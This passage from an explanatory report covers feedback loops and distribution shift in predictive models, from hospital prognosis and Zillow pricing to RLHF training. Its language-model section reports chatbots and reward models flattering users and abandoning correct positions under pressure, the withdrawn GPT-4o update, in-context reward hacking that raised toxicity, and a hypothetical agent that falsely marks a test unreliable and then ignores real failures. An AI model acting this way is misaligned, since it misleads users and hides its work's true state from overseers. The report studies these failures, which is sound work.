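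The theorem covers a model with one yes-or-no feature. It assumes that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that the model now decides which group gets treatment, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall after deployment. This holds however accurate the model was beforehand. Under these assumptions, the direction of the change in AUROC shows whether the model did harm, but only in combination with the treatment policy:

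| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

"Harm" here means a worse rate of the predicted outcome, so it does not count the side effects that untreated patients avoid. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases with ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with an increase in AUROC of more than 0.1. They leave to future work more realistic settings, such as models with many features and hospitals where doctors already chose whom to treat.

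They also proved that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every type of patient, either the treatment has not changed or the treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not improved anyone's outcome.

In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survive after the change. A calibration check would reveal this gap. The usual response is to retrain the model, which would then predict 20%. That prediction would be correct as long as the hospital kept denying these patients radiotherapy. The model would then be performatively stable and calibrated on current data, but still harmful.

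Retraining can reinforce such a decision. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. In the example, a model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital stops offering them ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO improves in the meantime, the hospital's records will not show that it could now save some of these patients, because none of them receive it.

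One remedy is *prediction under intervention*, which estimates a patient's outcome separately for each available treatment. For fast tumours, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, which is the comparison a doctor needs. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these models ideally need data from randomised trials. Using ordinary records instead requires assuming that they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The asthma case described earlier shows what can go wrong when a model ignores the effect of treatment.

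### Useful predictions that look wrong

A successful warning prevents the event it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within the next six hours. When doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone that keep the patient's blood pressure normal, the prediction appears in the records as a false alarm.

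Suppose 100 patients have a 40% risk of such an event and another 100 have a 10% risk. Without warnings, there are 50 events and the model's AUROC is 0.70. If doctors treat the high-risk patients, the AUROC falls as the treatment prevents more events. Preventing half of the high-risk group's events lowers the total to 30 and the AUROC to 0.60. Preventing three-quarters of them leaves both groups with a 10% rate and the AUROC at 0.50, the same as guessing.

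*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* found the same effect in a simulation based on a published health-record model. In the simulation, patients whom the model flagged received treatments that prevented some of their bad outcomes. The model's AUROC dropped significantly as the treatments became more common and more effective, although its ability to predict what would happen without treatment had not changed.

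Retraining can then undo the benefit. In the example above, if doctors prevent half the events, the retrained model estimates the risk for high-risk patients at 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, and so do the treatments. The event rate returns to 40%, and the next round of retraining brings the alerts back. The cycle alternates as in the road example, but here patients suffer preventable harm in every other round.

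Which kind of loop forms also depends on what staff do with a high score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares models that predict hospital readmission with models that predict death. A high readmission score can lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission, whereas a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that might have kept the patient alive.

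A pilot may not reveal which kind of loop will occur on a larger scale. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model generalises when people in the training sample, the wider population or both react to its predictions. For example, an employment agency might use a model to assign job training to people at high risk of long-term unemployment, testing it in Bavaria before introducing it across Germany. In the worst case, people in the sample fulfil the predictions while those in the wider population defy them. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error and illustrate them with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. The guarantee these limits provide weakens as the predictions affect more people, so the agency learns less reliably from the results. The limits cover the worst case and do not measure how job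 seekers reacted to a deployed model.

### Simulated retraining on intensive care records

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a self-fulfilling loop over many rounds of retraining. The simulation used the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the simulated model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor trusted it, the patient received palliative care and died, and the records then listed the prediction as correct.

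The effect is large from the start. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 would die and 900 would survive under normal care. A model with a false-positive rate of 20% wrongly predicts death for 180 of the survivors. If doctors always trust it, those 180 die too, so the records contain 280 deaths and no false positives.

Adam and colleagues measured the true false-positive rate on separate patients whose outcomes the model had not affected, which a real hospital might not have. After every update, they reset the decision threshold to keep the rate at 20% on the recorded data. The true rate kept rising because the threshold was based partly on false labels. The AUROC of a logistic regression model remained stable throughout. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but it predicted death for more and more of those who would have survived.

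The problem did show up in the AUROC when Adam and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees. The retrained models had a lower AUROC than a model trained on the first two years and never updated. Without the loop, the retrained models were better than the old one. A hospital therefore has to know whether a loop exists before it can decide whether retraining will help.

The size of the effect also depended on how the model was updated. The false-positive rate rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of data, and most slowly when it also used the original training data, whose labels were still correct. Retraining on only the previous year's data was among the worst options, although an earlier study of data from the same hospital had recommended it because it adapted fastest to a new record system. The method that works best for an ordinary distribution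 shift can therefore perform poorly when the model itself causes the shift.

Scepticism among the simulated doctors slowed the loop considerably. In one set of simulations, they followed the model a fixed 50% to 100% of the time, and the false-positive rate rose more slowly when they followed it less often. In another, they trusted the model less as its false-positive rate on the original data increased. This helped with XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, but not with random forests. The random forest's threshold rose so much that its false-positive rate on the original data fell, so the doctors trusted it more while it was getting worse on new patients.

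Adam and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model predicted. If the model above originally identified 60 of the 100 patients who would die, that share would jump from 60% to 86% (240 of 280). An improvement of that size soon after deployment would be suspicious.

Adam and colleagues also tried removing doubtful cases before retraining. Discarding every new patient for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. This finding may not apply elsewhere, because discarding those patients improved the AUROC on these data even without a loop. Random exploration, a remedy for the loops in the previous section, would be hard to use here. Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept a system that randomly gives different advice for similar patients.

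They describe their simulation as a worst case. It uses real patient records but invented reactions from doctors, and few doctors would withdraw treatment from every patient with a bad prediction. The simulation also leaves out patients who die after the model wrongly predicts survival, on the assumption that treatment could not have saved them.

### Effects observed in the housing market

These medical results come from a theorem, hypothetical intensive care examples, and two simulations that add invented reactions to real records, not from observing a deployed model. The study of police patrols in the previous section did find that patrols based on predictions reduced serious crime. The most detailed measurements of a complete loop come from the American property website Zillow.

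Zillow publishes an estimated value, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes. Sellers and buyers see it when they set or negotiate a price, and Zillow then uses listing and sale prices to update its estimates. A correlation between estimates and prices would not prove that the estimates influence anyone, because both reflect the quality of the home. Two research teams therefore used changes to Zillow's algorithm, which suddenly altered the estimates for reasons unrelated to any particular home.

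*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) studied home sales in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh around three updates in 2019. A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%. Once a home was on the market, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given listing price. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) estimated that raising the estimate by $10,000 increased the sale price by $1,500. It also found that a $10,000 higher sale price was associated with increases of at least $2,000 in the estimates for about 25 similar homes.

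An effect of 15% corresponds to a β of 0.15 in Hardt's equation, far too small for errors to grow. Even if each new estimate copied the last sale price exactly, a $10,000 error would shrink to $1,500 and then to $225. Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusion in simulations, where errors in the estimates for different homes also partly cancelled out. They then checked this conclusion against real prices. In the weeks after the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020, prices were unusually high in some postal areas and unusually low in others. These gaps disappeared within a few months, which suggests that Zillow's estimates did not perpetuate them.

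Malik and Manzoor agree that errors in estimates for individual homes fade, but they identify a slower loop that could make people rely on the estimates more. Suppose Zillow's estimate is $10,000 above what a home would otherwise have sold for. The estimate raises the sale price by $1,500, so Zillow measures an error of only $8,500. If the site then reports greater confidence, sellers may rely on it more, which reduces the measured error again. In their theoretical model, this continues until sale prices follow the estimates. The algorithm then appears perfectly accurate, although its estimates are no longer related to what buyers would have paid without it.

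The evidence for this slower loop is limited. Malik and Manzoor found that people's reliance on an estimate varied with the width of the range displayed beside it. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average range widened from 22.7% to 24.7%, even though the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%. The wider range would make sense if Zillow had previously been overconfident, but Malik and Manzoor acknowledge that it does not confirm their theory. The recovery after March 2020 does not rule the theory out, because a few months may be too short for reliance to change much. A better test would measure the 15% effect repeatedly over several years to see whether it grows.

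## Feedback loops in language models

A language model learns partly from people's ratings of its answers and partly from web text, some of which earlier models wrote. Both sources can create feedback loops over successive rounds of training. A faster loop can form without further training, when a model reads the results of its own earlier output during a conversation or task.

### How ratings become rewards

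Developers first train a language model to predict text and then usually adjust it with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts the raters' choices:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Raters compare some of the new answers, and the cycle repeats.

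Training can make a weak preference for an irrelevant feature much stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula gives lists a reward advantage of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the standard result that ideal training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s·r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If half of the model's answers were lists before training and s is 5, then 96% are lists afterwards.

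The mistake also becomes harder to correct. Two random answers to a prompt originally differed in format half the time and now differ only 7.5% of the time. Comparing two lists gives no evidence about whether a list was appropriate, so the next reward model learns little about the value of ordinary paragraphs. The lender that stopped lending to good applicants had the same problem.

### Length, confidence and agreement

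Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, vaguer or more flattering, while trying to keep everything else the same. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on 39.4% of these pairs, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. When only one of two answers in the training data used jargon, that answer won just 54.4% of the time.

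Newer reward models have different versions of these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them. On mathematics problems, the oldest gave higher scores to long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The reward models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

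*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. On questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they favoured a user's incorrect suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a single pattern from a reward model's internal activity. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right. Since agreement is sometimes part of a good answer, a bias towards it is harder to remove than a model's reliance on a marker on an X-ray.

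Shapira and colleagues measured how this affects the language model. They used prompts in which the user stated a false belief, and compared the reward model's scores for answers that agreed with the belief and answers that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement had the higher average score. They then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher and more correction on the rest, so optimisation amplified whichever tendency the reward model already had.

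Strong optimisation can make a type of answer more common even when its average score is lower. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing answers average 0.3, so weak optimisation makes them less common. At the higher strength s = 1, the average multiplier is 2.91 for agreeing answers and 2.72 for corrections, so agreement becomes more common because a few very persuasive agreeing answers outweigh the many poor ones.

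Penalising one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with and without a penalty for long answers. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| | No penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens (word pieces) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
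| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have considered the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The new problem appears only in the answers the model produces after training. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

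### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

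Changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins 0.84 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.60.

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and released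 the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

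The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to earn. Every formal measure looked normal or better before release, so the failure was silent except for warnings from people whose impressions had no formal weight in the decision.

Both of OpenAI's accounts are early self-assessments. Neither quantifies the problem or each change's contribution to it, so the role of user ratings is plausible but unproven.

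OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose between several default personalities. In the second account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes letting volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

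### Sycophancy in later models

Sycophancy remains common. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies messages that each described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0.

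*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who pressed for a particular answer. The models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. These rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one on which another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed.

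An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate to 3%, but in a separate set of conversations, the share in which it ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings rose from 1% to 15%. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and appropriate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8% without making the model colder, although the researchers had tuned that prompt using their own scoring rules.

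Sycophantic advice does not necessarily push people further towards what they already wanted. Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions, some with help from a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot gave mostly supportive arguments (62%), but it still narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. A version designed to be more sycophantic gave 77% supportive arguments and had no significant effect on the gap, so the extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit.

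Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This suggests that users do not always rate a more flattering model higher. The finding is consistent with OpenAI's A/B test, because the GPT-4o update changed several things at once and users may have liked some of the changes unrelated to flattery.

### Training on generated text

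A simple example of a loop through generated data starts with a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each round consists of drawing 100 values from the current distribution and fitting a new normal distribution to them. The fitted variance, calculated as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, is on average 1% smaller than the variance of the distribution that produced the sample. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

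Most runs end up below that average, because a few high-variance runs raise it. The median is about 13%. Each run's mean also drifts, by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (root mean square). Values that were rare at first soon stop appearing in the samples, and later rounds cannot recover them.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reported a similar loss, called *model collapse*, in language models trained on text generated by their predecessors. The rarer parts of the original distribution disappeared first.

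Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they added each generated batch to the real data, the models did not collapse. The normal distribution shows why. If each batch of 100 values joins all the earlier ones, the pool in round k contains 100k values, and the expected variance falls by 1/(100k²) of its current value. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original.

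### Mixtures of real and generated text

Hardt applies his analysis of retraining to this problem. Suppose a fraction λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is real text with a fixed distribution P*. If Pₜ is the model's distribution over the next word after t rounds, then

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λ(Pₜ − P*)

Each round therefore multiplies the model's error by λ. Even if 90% of the text is generated (λ = 0.9), retraining removes nine-tenths of the initial error in about 22 rounds.

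The share of real text can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. Hardt proves that the error disappears if the shares in successive rounds add up to infinity. For example, the error vanishes with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of the initial error remains with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

Keeping all the old data slows this correction. If 10% of each new batch is real and everything stays in the pool, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly like t^(−0.1), so removing nine-tenths of it takes about ten billion rounds. Accumulation protects a model that starts with good data, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, but for the same reason it preserves any errors that were there at the start.

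Hardt assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so with λ = 1 his model never changes. The normal distribution in the earlier example narrows because each sample is finite. A little real data also helps when samples are finite. If ten of the 100 values in each round are new draws from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value.

A more important assumption is that generated text reflects the model's probabilities. Suppose people use two equally good words for the same thing, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that samples in these proportions leaves them unchanged, but one that always chooses the likelier word uses it 100% of the time. If generated text then makes up half of the next training set, the likelier word's share rises to 80%. It stays at 80% in later rounds with the same mix, because the model already uses the word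 every time and the real text still uses it 60% of the time.

The same mechanism can amplify a social bias. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that bias grew less when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training distribution. They observed this in image classification, labelling the roles of people and objects in images, and text generation.

### How much web text is machine-written

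Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated how much of this text is already on the web. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between 2019 and 2026 and corrected for the detection software's errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited. That share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

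These figures describe all pages, not only new ones. Since the overall share is rising, new and rewritten pages probably contain AI text more often than existing pages do. Visokay and colleagues cite Graphite's finding that the share among newly published English-language articles rose sharply and then stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. The overall share can keep rising during such a plateau as long as the share among new pages is higher. A level share among new articles would not by itself explain why the overall rise has accelerated, but Graphite's data cover only part of the web.

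The 24% can't simply replace λ in Hardt's formula. It is a share of pages, not words, and it includes human writing that AI has only edited. People also choose which generated text to publish, so the published text is not a random sample of a model's output.

Developers can reduce their exposure to AI text by selecting sources. On the most widely linked websites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least connected ones. However, if people who read a lot of AI writing start to imitate it, P* itself will change, and filtered text will still carry the models' influence.

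### Loops within a single deployment

A language model's output can also affect its later behaviour without any retraining. Suppose a coding agent wrongly writes in a project's notes that a test is unreliable. The next day it reads the notes, ignores a real failure of that test and repeats the claim in a second note, which makes the mistake look like an established fact about the project.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly revised its social media posts to make them more engaging. Engagement rose with each round, but so did the posts' toxicity. Testing only the agent's first post would have missed most of this effect.

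Conversations can work in a similar way, because each answer influences the user's next message and both become part of the input for the next answer. In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues simulated, the most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position under pressure, without new evidence. Of the sycophantic passages that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, compared with the 80% expected if they had been spread evenly across the five replies in each conversation. Part of the difference may be due to the script, which gave the simulated user new arguments or forms of pressure at each turn.

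Starting a new conversation normally removes the earlier text from the model's input, but stored memories can carry some of it over. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

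## What happens when conditions change

A spurious feature harms a model's predictions only once its link to the outcome changes. Suppose a model gives a feature the weight w, and the feature's average value among patients with the same diagnosis moves by Δ. On average, the scores of those patients then move by

change in score = w · Δ

While Δ is zero, the scores stay the same no matter how large w is. Years of good results at an unchanged hospital therefore don't show that w is small.

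In the earlier example with two features, the marker had a weight of 2.94 and a value of +1 or −1. Suppose the hospital buys a new portable machine that prints no markers, so the value becomes −1 on every image. An ill patient with a visible shadow and a marker used to score 1.39 + 2.94 = 4.33, a 98.7% risk of pneumonia. The same patient now scores 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, a 17% risk. The model now classifies everyone as healthy.

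### Why the software raises no error

A trained model is a fixed calculation that turns any input of the right format into a number. Unless developers add a separate check, nothing compares new inputs with the training data. The model calculates its confidence from the same weights as its prediction. That is why its confidence stays high with the new machine, as at the second hospital, although half its answers are wrong.

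Someone would probably notice that this model had stopped flagging patients. A failure is harder to notice when the errors balance out, as at the two hypothetical hospitals with 500 alerts each.

Comparing predictions with true outcomes would reveal the problem, but the outcomes often arrive late. If a hospital predicts death within a year for 100 patients a day, it will have made 36,500 predictions before it knows all the outcomes for the first day. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

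### Sudden breaks, slow drift and self-caused shifts

A new X-ray machine or a pandemic causes a *sudden break* in conditions, while in a *slow drift* many small changes add up. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* lists several causes in hospitals, including changes in the patients, new treatments and changes in preventive care.

Slow drift is easy to miss from one month to the next. Suppose a hospital's model starts at 95% accuracy and loses 0.2 percentage points a month, and the hospital checks 1,000 cases each month. The difference between two monthly results has a standard error of about 1 point, so a drop of 0.2 points is too small to detect, even though the model loses about 7 points over three years.

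A sudden change can also hide a drift that began before it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used by the US Veterans Health Administration, therefore measures changes between 2016 and 2018 separately from those between 2019 and 2020. A single comparison of 2016 with 2020 would mix the effects of the pandemic with those of earlier changes.

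A *self-caused shift* comes from the system itself. A model's predictions can change behaviour, as in the loops described earlier, or a company can change the product that supplies the model's data.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like illness. Google hoped to produce these figures sooner than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes them after a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched only 1,152 data points.

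The formula for chance correlations gives the best of 50 million unrelated terms a correlation of only about 0.18 with 1,152 independent values. But flu figures for neighbouring weeks are far from independent, and any search that peaks in winter will match them well. The engineers removed some of these terms by hand, including searches about high school basketball. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), a critique by David Lazer and three colleagues in the journal *Science*, describes the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector".

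In 2009, a new strain of flu caused a pandemic outside the usual season, which suddenly broke the link between winter and flu. The model missed the pandemic, and Google revised the model that year.

The revised model's estimates were then too high in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. They were more than 50% too high during the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figures. The estimates still rose and fell like a flu season, so they looked plausible on their own. Comparing them with the CDC's reports would have exposed the problem much earlier, especially since one week's error helped to predict the next.

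Google's engineers and others blamed alarming news coverage, which could have led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues agree that this may have contributed, but point out that the errors lasted more than two years and that the model had worked during earlier flu scares. They suspect changes to Google's search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both features could increase flu-related searches without any increase in flu.

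The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not test whether those searches had caused the errors. If the explanation is right, Google caused the shift itself, through its search engine rather than its flu estimates. The gradual effect of new search features could also look like slow drift.

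A simple baseline did better. It forecast flu from older CDC reports and the time of year.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data and season | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Even CDC data that were three weeks old gave better estimates than Google's model. Flu levels usually change gradually, and the baseline kept receiving new flu measurements, so its errors could not last long. The combined method was the most accurate, which shows that searches did contain useful information. Google announced further changes to the model in October 2013 and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

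### The COVID-19 pandemic

The pandemic changed who came to hospital, which treatments they received and how people spent money. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, about 35% of surveyed banks reported that their machine learning models had performed worse. These were the banks' own assessments, so they show that the problem was common but not how much worse the models performed.

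Hospital studies have measured the effects of changed conditions, though mostly on research models. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* tested a model meant to identify people at high risk from COVID-19.

| Patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original development data | 0.73 |
| Flu patients aged 65 and over, in another database | 0.65 |
| Flu patients in other databases | 0.40–0.68 |
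| COVID-19 patients | 0.36–0.56 |

On some COVID-19 data, the model ranked patients worse than guessing would. But it also did badly on flu patients in several databases, so the new disease was probably not the only cause. The estimates are also uncertain. The best result for COVID-19 patients, 0.56, came from a database with only 89 cases of the predicted outcome.

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) examines models that predict death around the time of surgery. Their AUROC fell from about 0.95 before the pandemic to about 0.91 in the first wave. Retraining did not always help, and the AUROC of one retrained neural network dropped to about 0.75.

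*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* found that similar models built with automated software also got worse, in AUROC and in the trade-off between precision and the share of deaths identified. Neither training on only the most recent data nor weighting or rescaling the inputs made them more robust. The models that worked best during the pandemic mostly relied on different variables, or gave the same variables different importance. This suggests that the relation between patients' records and their risk had changed, a change that reweighting old data cannot fully correct.

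Some models stayed accurate after conditions changed. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* describes a model that predicts whether patients with a common lung cancer will die within a year. On later patients, it had an AUROC of 0.84 and stayed calibrated without adjustment. The death rate was 1.9% in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 81.8% in the tenth with the highest. The pandemic delayed treatment and changed surgical practice, but the model used only information available at diagnosis, and the stage at which doctors found the cancers changed only modestly. The most important inputs probably kept much of their relation to survival.

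The performance of a chest X-ray tool in live use at 12 US hospitals was also stable. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance* reports AUROCs of 0.69, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74 in four successive periods up to March 2021. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because developers had built the tool to detect COVID-19 and its accuracy was modest throughout.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow Offers, a programme that began in 2018, bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To make a profit, Zillow had to predict each home's resale price months in advance. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

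On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. The reduction equals roughly $31,000 for every home it bought that quarter. The company expected to lose another $240–265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

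Chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found prices too hard to forecast six months ahead and the business too expensive to fund. But Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff* reports that when Zillow paused its purchases two weeks earlier, it blamed a renovation backlog caused by labour and supply shortages.

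Both explanations could be right, because a company with a backlog has to forecast further ahead. If price changes in different months were independent, the typical forecast error would grow with the square root of time, so it would be 41% larger after six months than after three.

The market was also cooling. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America data on homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most. Sales of these homes were 48% higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth later fell to about 3%. A model trained on data from the boom could easily have predicted prices that were too high, although these figures measure the number of sales rather than prices.

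Selection could have caused losses even in a stable market. Suppose half of Zillow's offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low, so they are right on average. If 30% of owners accept the high offers and 10% accept the low ones, three-quarters of the homes Zillow buys are overpriced, and it overpays by an average of $10,000. Zillow's announcement does not include the figures needed to test this explanation. A runaway loop between Zillow's published estimates and sale prices is less likely, because the studies described earlier found that the estimates had too little influence on prices to sustain one.

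The case is therefore weak evidence about spurious correlations, but it illustrates the danger of learning outcomes late. Zillow learned how accurate a forecast was only when it resold the home, and it was buying three homes for every one it sold.

### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

A model can also fail because its training data contain nothing like the new conditions. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

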